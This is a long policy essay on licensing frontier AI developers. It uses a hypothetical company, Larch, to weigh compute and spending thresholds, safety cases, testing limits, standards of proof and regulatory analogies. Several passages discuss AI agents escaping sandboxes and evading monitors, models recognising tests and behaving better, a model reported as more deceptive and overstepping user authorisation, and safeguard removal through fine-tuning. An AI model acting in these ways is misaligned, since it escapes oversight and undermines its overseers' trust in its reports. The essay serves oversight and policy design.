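Epoch AI's author admits that the evidence is poor. Companies rarely publish how much compute they use, and developers can train a model to do well on tests without making it equally good at real work, which would make progress look faster than it is. But some comparisons are hard to dismiss. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3, from 2020, and does substantially better on a standard test of knowledge.

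A threshold might also go out of date more slowly than these averages suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that some of the most important improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. In one comparison, the modern design for language models was 6.3 times as efficient as an older one at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If this pattern holds, a small developer gains less from new methods than Larch does. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 operations, and Larch's run is about 90 million times larger.

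A fixed threshold also continues to cover models that are no longer at the frontier. Training Meta's Llama 3 405B, which has been free to download since 2024, took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, according to an Austrian regulator's estimate cited in Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*. The EU still presumes that a model trained with this much compute poses a systemic risk, although much better models have since appeared.

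### Capability that the count leaves out

The formula also works less well for models that gain much of their ability after pretraining. Ball and Ramakrishnan write that when legislators first chose compute thresholds, experts thought pretraining took about 99% of the compute. By mid-2025, industry observers estimated that later stages took 10% to 20%, much of it for reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* adds that OpenAI and Anthropic were then expanding reinforcement learning so quickly that they did not expect to keep up the pace for more than a year or two.

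A regulator could include this compute in the total, but someone would have to decide what counts. In reinforcement learning, a model may attempt a task many times, and the developer may discard most of the attempts. Developers also use one model to write training material for another, and restart runs that fail. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether any of this compute should count. They warn that states could answer differently, so that the same model would need a licence in one state but not in another.

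A developer can avoid most of the training compute by copying an existing model. DistilBERT, an early example of distillation, kept 97% of the original model's ability and took only 3% of the compute. At that ratio, a distilled copy of Larch's model would need 2.7 × 10^24 operations, well below the EU's threshold. The EU has partly closed this gap by adding the original model's compute to the distilled model's total (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). This works when Larch distils its own model, but it is much harder to apply to a rival that collects Larch's answers through fraudulent accounts and denies it.

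*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a finished model usually takes less than 1% of the compute used to pretrain it. Under the EU's guidelines, someone who modifies a model takes on duties like the original developer's only if the change uses more than a third of the original compute, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. A customer who removed Larch's safeguards with 1% of the original compute would be far below that threshold.

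Finally, a model can do better if it spends longer on a problem or tries it repeatedly. In Ansari's illustration, a capability that would normally take 10^26 operations of training takes only 10^24, because extra computation during use makes up for the reduced training. None of the three threshold systems Ansari compared, in the EU, the United States and Britain, counted this extra computation.

*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) recommends that any measure of a model's potential include the compute used to run it. But when Larch applies for a licence, nobody knows how much compute its future customers will use on a problem. Writing one token takes about two operations per active parameter, or 10^12 for Larch's model. A customer who used 10^20 operations on a single task could have the model write 100 million tokens, and Larch's testers may never have tried that. Very heavy use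 would at least require a large cluster, which a register of chips would show.

### Capability, spending or a line that moves

A capability threshold is based on what makes a model dangerous. The law could require a licence for any model that completes the AI Security Institute's simulated network attack in at least three of ten attempts. A developer could not know before training whether its model would qualify, so this trigger wouldn't work for a training licence. Ball and Ramakrishnan also warn that it would reward developers for not looking for dangerous capabilities. If a high score meant months of delay, Larch's managers might prefer a short test that gives the model little thinking time.

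A threshold based on a developer's size avoids this problem, because Larch's accountants know its research spending whether or not anyone tests the model. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect such a threshold to need fewer updates than a compute line, because companies at the frontier change more slowly than their models. A developer might split its research among several companies to keep each one below the $1 billion they suggest, but banking law already treats companies under common control as one, and such a split would be obvious in an industry with so few frontier developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that the approach would be inadequate if small companies could build very dangerous models. They think strict rules on possession might then be necessary, but worry about the effect on personal liberty.

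Revenue is a worse guide than research spending, because a company can earn a lot just by selling access to other companies' models.

The Commission may change the EU's threshold or add other tests of capability, according to Freshfields. It may also designate individual models as posing a systemic risk, as the guidelines reproduced by PPC Land (2025) explain. A developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that it should not be classified this way, but Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that the developer has to prove it. After a public consultation, the Commission already raised its proposed lower threshold, which helps to identify general-purpose models, from 10^22 to 10^23, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*.

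A regulator must decide what a compute threshold is for before updating it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites an estimate that the compute behind notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, a threshold that started at 9 × 10^25 would have to rise to about 1.5 × 10^27 after two years to catch only the newest frontier models, but fall to 10^25 or less to keep catching every model as capable as Larch's. Raising the threshold suits a licence aimed at unknown dangers, which will probably appear first in the most advanced models. If the licence is aimed at a known danger, such as the ability to attack hospital networks, a falling threshold is more suitable because that ability remains dangerous however little compute it takes to produce.

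Each kind of threshold makes its own mistakes.

| Threshold | Wrongly includes | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed line at 10^25 operations | A new model as large as Llama 3 405B and no more capable | A cheap model that a rival secretly distils from Larch's |
| Capability test | A harmless model that saw the test's answers in training | A model that becomes good at hacking only when a customer gives it a new tool |
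| $1 billion a year in research spending | A large company whose models are years behind | A start-up that buys a stolen copy of Larch's weights |
| $500 million a year in AI revenue | A company that only resells access to other companies' models | A laboratory that uses its model to trade shares and sells nothing |
| Line the regulator updates | A university whose model is weak but large enough to pass a lowered line | An efficient model that appears a month before the next update |

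### A combined design

A legislature could combine several of these thresholds so that each catches some cases the others miss. Owners of large clusters would register their chips and their biggest customers, but would not need permission. A developer would need a company-wide licence if it planned a training run above 10^25 operations or spent more than $1 billion a year on general-purpose AI research. The licence would require security measures and monitoring of agents from the first day of training, and tests at several checkpoints. A company that held unpublished weights from a licensed developer would need a licence too.

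The developer would need separate approval only if a checkpoint or finished model passed a published capability threshold. It would then have to wait for that approval before using the model widely internally, offering access to it or publishing its weights. The authority could approve access without approving publication of the weights.

Larch would apply for its company licence in January, before the training run in March. Suppose a checkpoint completes the simulated attack in June. Larch could finish training under its existing conditions, but the authority would have to approve the monitoring before Larch could give the model to all its engineers in August. In October, the authority might let Larch sell access but still be deciding whether it could release the weights. If no checkpoint had crossed the threshold, Larch would have launched on schedule.

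This design does not use capability tests to decide who needs a company licence, so a developer could not escape regulation altogether by testing badly, though it could still avoid the separate approval. To prevent this, the authority would have to run some tests itself and give the model as much time to work on each task as a determined criminal would. The design also does little about a small company or a foreign laboratory that distils a dangerous model without passing either of the first two thresholds. Officials might learn about the model only after its release, and they could not recall the weights if the developer had published them.

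To keep covering models as capable as Larch's over the longer term, the authority would have to lower the compute line as training methods improved. If training became ten times more efficient each year, a model that capable would need only 9 × 10^22 operations after three years. This is below the 10^23 at which the EU's guidelines start to treat a model as general-purpose, so the authority would have to license many ordinary developers or stop controlling training at that level of capability. At Gundlach's rate of 1.6-fold a year, the same fall in compute would take almost 15 years. Barnett's answer is to restrict research that makes training more efficient, but in the United States a ban on publishing it would be a prior restraint in the constitutional sense.

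## What should an applicant have to prove, and who should decide?

The combined design does not specify what Larch, the hypothetical developer, would have to show at each step or who would judge it. Aircraft makers already go through a similar process. A company that wants to sell a new airliner in the United States first discusses the design with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The two agree on tests, the company runs them on the ground and in the air, and the FAA approves the design after verifying the results.

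*Certified Safe* adapts this process to AI. A federal agency would authorise training. While the model trained, the agency and the developer would draw up requirements for release and experiments to test each one. A developer that met them all would receive a document stating how it may offer the model.

### One model at four stages

If Larch's model needed approval at every stage, the process might look like this.

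| Stage | Evidence due | Decision | Conditions | Grounds for revocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, from March | Security plan, forecast of the model's abilities, results from smaller runs | Whether to allow one run, up to a stated amount of compute | No internet access, monitoring of agents, tests at checkpoints | Hiding an escape, or training past the limit |
| Internal use, from August | Capability tests, drills of the monitoring system | Whether a small group may use the model, and later all engineers | Monitoring of every agent that uses tools, and a way to halt them | Switching off the monitoring, or using the model for work outside the licence |
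| Release, from October | Full test results, a report from outside evaluators, tests of the safeguards against misuse | Whether Larch may sell access and, separately, whether it may publish the weights | Checks on customers who want the riskiest features | False evidence, or safeguards that users routinely defeat |
| After release | Incident reports and repeat tests | Whether sales may continue | Ability to withdraw the model at once | A danger Larch cannot control, or a major change it did not report |

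Before training, officials can check little except Larch's security, so Larch could also train a smaller model the same way and show how it behaved. OpenAI did something similar in August 2026. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* quotes the company as saying it was using smaller-scale training to gather "more evidence of alignment" before going ahead with its largest run. Alignment here means how reliably a model does what people intend.

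An authority could take many of its training conditions from what developers now do voluntarily. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says frontier training should run without live internet access, and that the company has teams of its strongest models try to break out of its closed environments. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes other proposals from the company, including records that agents cannot alter and an alarm that automatically pauses a run.

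Under the timing in *Certified Safe*, Larch would learn some of the requirements for release only after it had spent much of its money on training. The authority could reduce this problem by publishing its standard tests and pass marks in January and adding a requirement later only if a checkpoint showed something unexpected.

Internal use should begin with a few people. In July 2026, OpenAI let a limited number of staff use a model built for long tasks. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the model failed in ways that its tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests, added monitoring and then restored limited access. Drug trials also start small, usually with a few dozen volunteers, and grow to hundreds and then thousands of patients.

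At release, the authority needs to know that the model on sale is the one it approved. *Certified Safe* warns that a company might deploy a different one. Larch could give the authority a cryptographic hash of the approved model's weights, which is a short code computed from the weight file. Altering even one number in the file would change the code, so an inspector could later compute the hash of the file on Larch's servers and compare the two.

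OpenAI already requires an internal safety review before it moves a model from research to internal use, and another before release. Its *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before deployment for a model with "High" capability, and during development for a "Critical" one, even if the company doesn't plan to release it. A committee of OpenAI leaders makes recommendations, and the company's leadership can approve or reject them. Such reviews can stop a release. According to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own tests showed that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and too ready to go beyond what users had authorised. A licence would keep much of this procedure but move the final decision outside the company.

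### How a safety case works

A list of test scores doesn't explain why the scores mean that a model is safe enough. A safety case has to supply that explanation. It starts with a claim, gives an argument for the claim, and offers evidence for each step of the argument. For internal use in August, part of Larch's safety case might read:

- **Claim:** Larch's agents are very unlikely to break into outside computers.
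- **Argument:** To do so, an agent would have to get through the network barrier and also escape the monitor, which halts any agent it catches.
- **Evidence:** In 1,000 deliberate attempts, agents got through the barrier 10 times. In separate drills, the monitor missed 5% of simulated break-ins.

If the two protections fail independently, an attempt succeeds with probability

*0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005*

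or once in 2,000. But an agent clever enough to find a hole in the barrier may also be good at hiding from the monitor. If the monitor missed every agent that got through, one attempt in 100 would succeed, which is 20 times as many. A reviewer should therefore ask what the monitor did in the ten cases where the barrier failed. Even if it caught all ten, that would not prove much, because a monitor that misses a quarter of such agents would still catch ten in a row about once in 18 tries.

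The main advantage of a safety case over a checklist is that its argument shows what safety depends on. Larch might pass separate tests of its barrier and its monitor, but only the argument would show that its safety depends on the two being independent.

The idea of a safety case came to AI from older industries such as nuclear power and aviation. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) judged that developers could already produce rudimentary safety cases but would probably need research breakthroughs to do so for future systems, because nobody can see clearly how a model works inside and people can use it for almost anything. Two years later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI would like these documents to become full safety cases but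 calls that an "aspirational north star", because each new level of capability makes AI systems behave in more complex ways. The proposal covers only training by reinforcement learning, so Larch would need another case for internal use and a third for release.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises AI researchers for departing from methods that safety engineers have developed over decades. But those methods have sometimes failed. A British military aircraft, a Nimrod, had a safety case when it caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. An official review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and had missed the danger that destroyed it. An AI authority would therefore need staff whose job is to attack the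 applicant's argument, and should probably reward outsiders who find a flaw in it.

### Can tests carry the burden of proof?

Tests are good at proving that a model is dangerous. If Larch's model breaks into a simulated hospital network, the authority knows that it can. If it doesn't break in, the testers may have given it too little time or the wrong tools.

Tests also become less useful as models improve. METR, like AISI, measures models by the length of task they can complete, but it no longer has enough long tasks for the strongest models. When several models complete nearly every task, the scores can't show which is more capable or how much more it could do. The authority would have to keep writing harder tests, and a test that takes an expert weeks to complete is expensive to write and check.

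According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), OpenAI wants to set capability thresholds partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A model that gives every correct next word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and better models score lower. This measure doesn't run out of hard questions, but InfoCom's Greek report *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that laboratories can't easily compare their scores, outsiders can't verify the ones OpenAI published, and the measure misses improvements from letting a model reason step by step.

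Rare failures cause a different problem. If a model behaves well in *n* independent runs, a common statistical rule puts the highest plausible failure rate at about

*3 ÷ n*

with 95% confidence. After 1,000 clean runs, the model might still fail 0.3% of the time. If customers gave it a million tasks a day, that would be 3,000 failures daily. Anthropic's review found that its models had broken into real computers in about one test run in 23,500. A test with 1,000 runs would have only a 4% chance of catching a failure that rare, and Larch would need about 70,000 runs for a 95% chance.

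This calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use, but a model may recognise a test and behave better. Volkswagen's diesel cars did this until regulators exposed it in 2015. Their software detected emissions tests and cut pollution during them, while on the road some cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen's engineers planned the deception, but an AI model might learn something similar in training without anyone at Larch intending it. If the model recognised 90% of the tests and always behaved well in those, only 100 of the 1,000 clean runs would be evidence of its normal behaviour, and the highest plausible failure rate would rise from 0.3% to 3%.

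Researchers exposed Volkswagen's emissions cheating by measuring cars on the road, and an AI authority could similarly examine records of a model's real work, starting with limited internal use. OpenAI's September guidelines suggest that developers track how often models recognise tests and stop if the figure gets too high. That is a sensible condition for a licence, although the figure could miss cases where a model recognised a test without mentioning it.

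Tests therefore can't meet the whole burden of proof, especially when Larch argues that the model is incapable of doing harm. They are more useful for checking controls. An outside team can attack the network barrier and the monitor directly, and a barrier can hold even if the model detects that it is being tested. OpenAI now wants the first industry threshold to depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model, which is easier to test than whether the model will ever try to cause harm.

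### Three standards of proof

The authority also needs a rule for deciding when the evidence is good enough. It could require proof of safety, reasonable assurance of safety, or only the absence of demonstrated danger. The choice matters most when the evidence is mixed.

| Evidence | Proof of safety | Reasonable assurance | No demonstrated danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model broke out of a test environment and Larch has not fixed the cause | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
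| No break-outs, but the model often recognised the tests | Refuse | Refuse, or allow limited use | Approve |
| No break-outs, little sign of test recognition, and outside attackers failed to defeat the controls | Refuse | Approve | Approve |

Requiring applicants to prove safety would in practice be a ban. A standard of "no demonstrated danger" would be too lenient, because it would reward Larch for running easy tests. That standard suits an emergency order better, because there the government has to find the danger.

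Reasonable assurance, the nuclear standard, is the most workable of the three, but on its own it gives Larch very little guidance. Aviation shows how a regulator can make such a standard precise. For large airliners, the FAA expects a failure that would destroy the plane to be "extremely improbable", which engineers usually interpret as less than one such failure per billion flight hours. Nobody could show this with test flights alone, since by the same rule it would take three billion hours without an accident, so engineers combine the known failure rates of the parts. A neural network has no parts with known failure rates, so an AI authority can't use aviation's number. It could still specify what counts as reasonable assurance for each risk, such as a monitor that catches 99% of break-ins simulated by an independent team.

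Drug regulators weigh benefits against harms, and may approve a cancer drug with severe side effects because the alternative is worse. This approach works less well for catastrophic risks from AI, because a patient can decide whether to take the drug, whereas people who never use Larch's model could still die in an attack that it made possible. An AI authority could set minimum protections that no benefit can outweigh, just as the FAA doesn't excuse a weak wing however much passengers want to travel. The standard should also be higher for publishing weights than for selling access, because publication can't be undone.

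Dario Amodei proposed something close to this on 30 November. Under his plan, the government could block training or deployment if a model's capabilities passed certain levels without a matching improvement in safeguards, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). OpenAI said the same day that developers should demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems. Anthropic and OpenAI both accept that the developer should supply the evidence, but OpenAI left open how to enforce the rule and what part governments should play.

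### Who should make the decision?

**An expert agency** can learn from each application it reviews. Smith considers three options for licensing AI in the United States. The Commerce Department already tests models and runs export controls. The Energy Department has national laboratories, supercomputers and long experience with nuclear secrets. Congress could also create a new agency, which would have a clearer purpose but would need time to hire people. Smith thinks speed may be the most important quality in a licensing agency.

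Staffing is a serious obstacle because most experts work for companies and universities. *Certified Safe* (2024) expected each developer to release a new generation every year or two, but in 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, and planned GPT-6.1 Astra for October. If ten companies each submitted four models a year and each model needed three approvals, the authority would make 120 decisions a year, more than two a week. It would also need its own computers to repeat important tests, and salaries high enough to compete with those at the companies it supervised.

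**A minister** can act quickly on secret intelligence and answers to elected politicians. But ministers rarely have the technical knowledge to judge a safety case, and developers would struggle to plan around a standard that could change with the minister. The Commerce Secretary's June letter to Anthropic was quick but lacked an explanation. A minister is better suited to issuing emergency orders than routine licences.

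Private evaluators could supply some of the missing staff. The FRONTIER Act relies on them, and under Amodei's plan either public agencies or licensed outsiders would run the compulsory tests. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* objects that under Anthropic's draft bill, AI companies could end up paying the evaluators who judge them.

A field experiment in Gujarat, India, which Esther Duflo and colleagues published in 2013, supports this objection and suggests a remedy. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors systematically reported readings just below the legal limit when the true readings were higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors reported more truthfully,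 and the factories then polluted less. Larch could likewise pay a fee to the authority, which would choose the evaluator and pay it the same amount whatever it found. But with so few qualified organisations, the authority would have few evaluators to assign at random, and they might still hope for jobs at the companies they inspected.

Aircraft certification also shows the danger of leaving too much to the applicant. The FAA lets some Boeing employees do certification work on its behalf. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, a congressional investigation found that some of these employees had not passed safety concerns on to the FAA. American airlines still have an excellent safety record. *Certified Safe* reports two deaths since 2010, but that figure predates the collision near Washington that killed 67 people in January 2025.

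A court is independent of both the developer and the government, and it makes each side answer the other's evidence. But judges have no laboratory or technical staff, and hearing every application from the beginning would be slow. Courts are better suited to reviewing refusals, though the *Freedman* safeguards might require the government to go to a judge before stopping the publication of weights.

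Anthropic and OpenAI disagree about how much power the agency should have. Anthropic's June 2026 framework calls for an agency that can block or withdraw models, with the FAA as its example, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. In OpenAI's blueprint from the same month, the role of CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, would be to evaluate the most capable models and recommend changes, but "not to approve or block deployments" (quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*). OpenAI's arrangement would be cheaper and faster, but CAISI could do nothing if Larch ignored a recommendation in October.

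Splitting the work among these bodies seems better than giving it all to one. Private evaluators would test the model, the agency would decide on the application, a minister could order an emergency halt, and a court would hear appeals.

### Access and secrecy

An evaluator who receives only the finished product, with its safeguards on, can't find out what the model would do without them. A proper review needs the model with its safeguards off, its checkpoints, its written reasoning, and the records of what agents did during training. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Amodei would go further and place independent evaluators inside companies with "employee-like access". This would make it harder for a developer to choose what evaluators see, as OpenAI could when it limited METR's investigation to one week. Each added evaluator could also leak the weights,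 so the authority would have to check evaluators' backgrounds and supervise their work on secure machines.

Some tests will be secret because they reveal how to attack a power grid or make a pathogen. Evaluators would need security clearances, which can take months to get and rule out many foreign experts. Classified tests also make it harder for Larch to contest a refusal. The policy analyst Dean Ball, whom thezvi quotes, thinks a civilian agency using mostly unclassified tests is less likely to become an informal licensing authority. The agency could keep the dangerous details secret and still tell Larch which ability caused concern, how the model scored, and what would count as an adequate fix.

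### What happens if the authority does not answer?

American drug law has tried both allowing sales unless the regulator objects and requiring the regulator's approval first. After a poisonous medicine killed more than 100 people in 1937, Congress required companies to show that new drugs were safe before selling them. If the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not object within 60 days, the company could start selling. In 1960 a manufacturer applied to sell thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe. An FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept it off the market by repeatedly finding the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time. A less stubborn reviewer might have let the deadline pass. In 1962 Congress extended the deadline to 180 days and required the FDA to approve a drug before it could be sold.

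For AI, what happens when the authority misses its deadline could depend on whether Larch can undo the release. The authority might have 30 days to decide on a complete application, and could extend this once by 30 days if it gave written reasons. If it still had not decided, Larch could sell access to the model, because it could withdraw the model later. Larch could not publish the weights, but it could ask a court to order a decision. The authority would also need a way to reject incomplete applications early, or companies would submit poor evidence and wait for the deadline to pass.

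Short deadlines may lead regulators to approve unsafe products. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found in 2008 that drugs the FDA approved just before its deadlines later had more safety problems than other drugs, though FDA staff disputed some of the data. FDA reviews now usually take six to ten months. That is too long for a model that rivals may match in half a year, so the authority would have to do most of its review during training.

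A provisional licence could help when the evidence is incomplete. Larch might sell access to 1,000 vetted customers for 90 days while evaluators watched for problems, and then apply for full release. Without an expiry date, the licence could easily become permanent. A provisional licence wouldn't work for publishing weights, because publication can't be undone.

If the authority refuses an application, it should publish its reasons, leaving out trade secrets and anything that would help an attacker. The reasons would show other developers what the authority expects and let a judge check whether it had treated similar applicants alike. The applicant could appeal first to a panel of experts who had no part in the decision, and then to a court. The panel would have two weeks to answer. The refusal would stand during the appeal, since otherwise companies would appeal just to gain time.

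### Changes, revocation and penalties

An approval covers a particular version of a model, but Larch will want to update it. Larch might put off fixing security flaws if every small correction needed a new licence, but if no change needed one, it could replace the model after approval. Boeing, for example, increased the power of the flight-control software that later caused the two crashes after the first safety assessment, and some of the FAA staff responsible didn't know.

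Since 2022, American law has let the FDA approve a medical device together with a plan for future changes to it. The manufacturer can then make those changes without applying again. Larch's release licence could include a similar plan. Larch could fix errors and strengthen safeguards freely, and would report any further training. It would have to wait for approval if the new version did much better on a dangerous task or gained a new kind of tool.

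An AI authority should also be able to withdraw only part of a permission. After a panel blew out of a Boeing 737-9 in flight in January 2024, the FAA grounded similar planes until airlines had inspected them, but did not cancel the design's approval. An AI authority could likewise suspend one feature or one kind of use. Suspending everything might stop the work needed to fix the problem. When OpenAI paused many of its projects in August until they met stricter security rules, it moved safety work to the new systems first.

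The authority would fully revoke a license if the developer lied, hid a serious incident or repeatedly ignored orders. Stopping sales is easy, but Larch would still have the weights. The authority could order Larch to delete them, but couldn't be sure that no copy remained.

Fines have to take account of breaches that nobody discovers. To deter a company that cares only about money, a fine must exceed

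*gain from the breach ÷ chance of being caught*

If Larch secretly used an unapproved model for 120 days and gained $25 million a day, it would make $3 billion. With an even chance of discovery, the fine would have to exceed $6 billion to deter this. A fine of $10 million a day, the FRONTIER Act's rate for defying an emergency order, would total only $1.2 billion. Congress could raise the fine or improve the odds of discovery. *Certified Safe* recommends better protection for whistleblowers, which is probably the cheapest way to detect hidden internal use. Executives who knowingly submit false test results should face prosecution personally, because a fine falls mostly on shareholders.

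A licence should not protect Larch from lawsuits unless Congress deliberately chooses that. Amodei wants companies to remain liable for harm even when they follow the new rules. Courts have reached different results for other products. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court blocked many claims over medical devices that had passed the FDA's strictest review. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, it let a patient sue over a drug's warnings even though the FDA had approved them. The results differed because the statutes were worded differently, so an AI licensing law should state whether a licence blocks lawsuits.

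If Congress also required insurance, as Weil proposes, the amount should match what insurers are willing to sell. A law requiring $100 billion of cover that no insurer offered could stop a launch however good the developer's safety case was.

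## What would licensing cost, and who could abuse it?

The United States has licensed commercial reactors since the 1950s, long enough to show the drawbacks strict licensing can have. In a May 2025 order, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025), President Trump accused the NRC of "throttling nuclear power development". Between 1954 and 1978 the government authorised 133 reactors that were later completed. Of those authorised since, only two have entered commercial operation, Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia. However, most of the problems at Vogtle had causes other than the NRC.

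### Vogtle and NuScale

Vogtle's owners applied for a licence in March 2008 and received it in February 2012. The reactors entered service in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late, so licensing took roughly four of the sixteen years from application to completion. Inside Climate News' *Two Years After Completion, Plant Vogtle Still Looms Over the Nuclear Debate* gives the original price as about $14 billion. According to the Department of Energy's *Advanced Nuclear Pathways to Commercial Liftoff* (2024), the projected cost was still about $17 billion shortly before the reactors' designer, Westinghouse, went bankrupt in 2017, then jumped to about $26 billion and ended at $32 billion.

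Most of that increase came after the NRC granted the licence. Fortune (2023) reports that work began with incomplete designs and that managers repeatedly set unrealistic schedules. Builders also struggled with bad wiring and with defective parts from off-site factories. The Department of Energy puts the construction cost, without interest, at about $15,000 per kilowatt in 2024 prices. It attributes $3,800 of that to inefficiencies particular to Vogtle and $2,900 to building the design for the first time.

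NuScale, which designs small reactors, spent over $500 million and 2 million hours of labour preparing its licence application, according to World Nuclear News' *NuScale SMR receives US design certification approval*, and gave the NRC more than 2 million pages of supporting documents. It applied at the end of 2016, and the NRC certified the design in January 2023. By then NuScale wanted to sell a version with 77-megawatt modules instead of the approved 50-megawatt ones. That version needed another review, which ended in May 2025, according to the Department of Energy's *NRC Approves NuScale Power's Uprated Small Modular Reactor Design* (2025). An AI developer's products change within months, so it could easily receive approval for a version it no longer wants to sell.

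The $500 million overstates the cost of licensing, because NuScale would have had to design and test its reactor anyway. The NRC's *Lessons Learned from the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Staff's Review* (2022) says the company hadn't finished important tests when it applied and changed the design substantially during the review. The review also dealt with serious questions, such as whether the nuclear reaction could restart after the emergency cooling system came on. But the NRC never told NuScale what the review was likely to cost, and its staff sometimes spent a lot of effort on points that mattered little to safety.

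In November 2023, NuScale and a group of Utah utilities cancelled the first plant NuScale had planned, after the expected price of its electricity rose by about half and too few utilities signed up to buy it.

### How much of the cost came from regulation?

The NRC completed reviews for 14 new reactors under the process that Vogtle used, but owners built only two of them. Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues explain in *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (2026) that the recession held down demand for electricity while fracking made gas cheap. Faster licensing might have let some owners start before gas prices fell, but they would then have had to compete with cheap gas.

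Regulation raised nuclear costs much more in the 1970s and 1980s. The average wait for a construction permit rose from 13 months in 1966 to 37 months in 1970. A court decision in 1971 required an environmental review for every licence, which added about two years to pending cases. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission imposed new requirements on reactors that companies were already building. At Beaver Valley in Pennsylvania, the first reactor went from construction permit to operating licence in six years, and the second took thirteen.

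*Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns* (Forsyth, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much each party contributed to overruns. It compares a well-run American reactor project of 1987 with a typical one, which cost $1.31 billion more and took 26 months longer. In its model, work that builders had to redo accounts for 47.7% of the extra cost, and the regulator is responsible for 36.1% of that. The regulator therefore caused about 17% of the overrun through redone work, not counting any share of the interest or lost productivity.

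That 17% depends on the assumption that the regulator caused the problems of unfinished designs, and it leaves out whatever regulation added to the cost of the well-run project. Forsyth and colleagues cite older research that attributes 72% of the rise in construction costs between 1976 and 1987 to indirect costs such as engineering and supervision, much of it for reviews, inspections and paperwork. Regulation was probably a major cause of rising costs in those years and a smaller one at Vogtle.

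### What the safety record can and can't prove

Nobody has shown that radiation from an American commercial power reactor has killed a member of the public. Our World in Data, a statistics site, estimates that nuclear power causes about 0.03 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity worldwide, including deaths from Chernobyl and Fukushima. Its estimate for coal is about 25, mostly from air pollution.

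A large reactor produces about 8 terawatt-hours a year, so if a year's delay kept coal plants running in its place, those figures imply nearly 200 deaths. The true American number is probably lower, because the coal estimate relies heavily on older European plants. In his order, Trump likewise complains that the NRC ignores the risks of other energy sources. Reactors might kill so few people because the rules work or because the rules are stricter than necessary, so the safety record can't settle whether the NRC was too strict.

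Congress and the president have both tried to speed up licensing. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 directed the NRC not to "unnecessarily limit" nuclear power and lowered its hourly fee for advanced reactor applicants to less than half the usual rate. Trump's order requires a decision on any new reactor within 18 months and caps the fees the agency can collect, so that it can't earn more by taking longer.

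The NRC (2026) says it finished one licence renewal in under 12 months, its fastest ever. Rewriting the rules has been slower. In March 2026 the agency said it would meet the order's deadline of 23 November (Nuclear News, *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline*, 2026), but a September timetable from the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) gave February 2027 for the final rules on radiation and environmental reviews. Guerra and Khlaaf warn that the rush could lead regulators to approve unsafe designs, and it will take years of operation to find out whether it has.

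### Benefits that arrive late

Waiting times can grow quickly when applications increase faster than staff. In the 1960s the nuclear regulator's caseload grew sixfold while its staff grew by half, so each employee had four times as much work. An AI authority would face the same danger if companies kept releasing models faster.

In an earlier example, holding back a model from Larch, the hypothetical AI developer, cost the public $500 million a month. At that rate, if 40 models a year each waited one month, the public would lose $20 billion a year. In the break-even example, that loss alone would raise the probability of disaster needed to justify a licence from 2% to 4%. If only five models a year needed approval, the loss would be $2.5 billion. Keeping the number of covered models small could therefore save more than hiring reviewers would.

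Of the delays licensing could cause, critics worry most about slower cyber defence. Stout argues that billions of devices need protection and that subscriptions at $200 a month can't provide it, whereas free models could check messages and logs cheaply on the devices themselves. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue more broadly for strengthening defences everywhere rather than limiting who has powerful models, because they expect dangerous capabilities to spread whatever governments do. A country that relied on keeping such models scarce would be badly prepared once someone published one.

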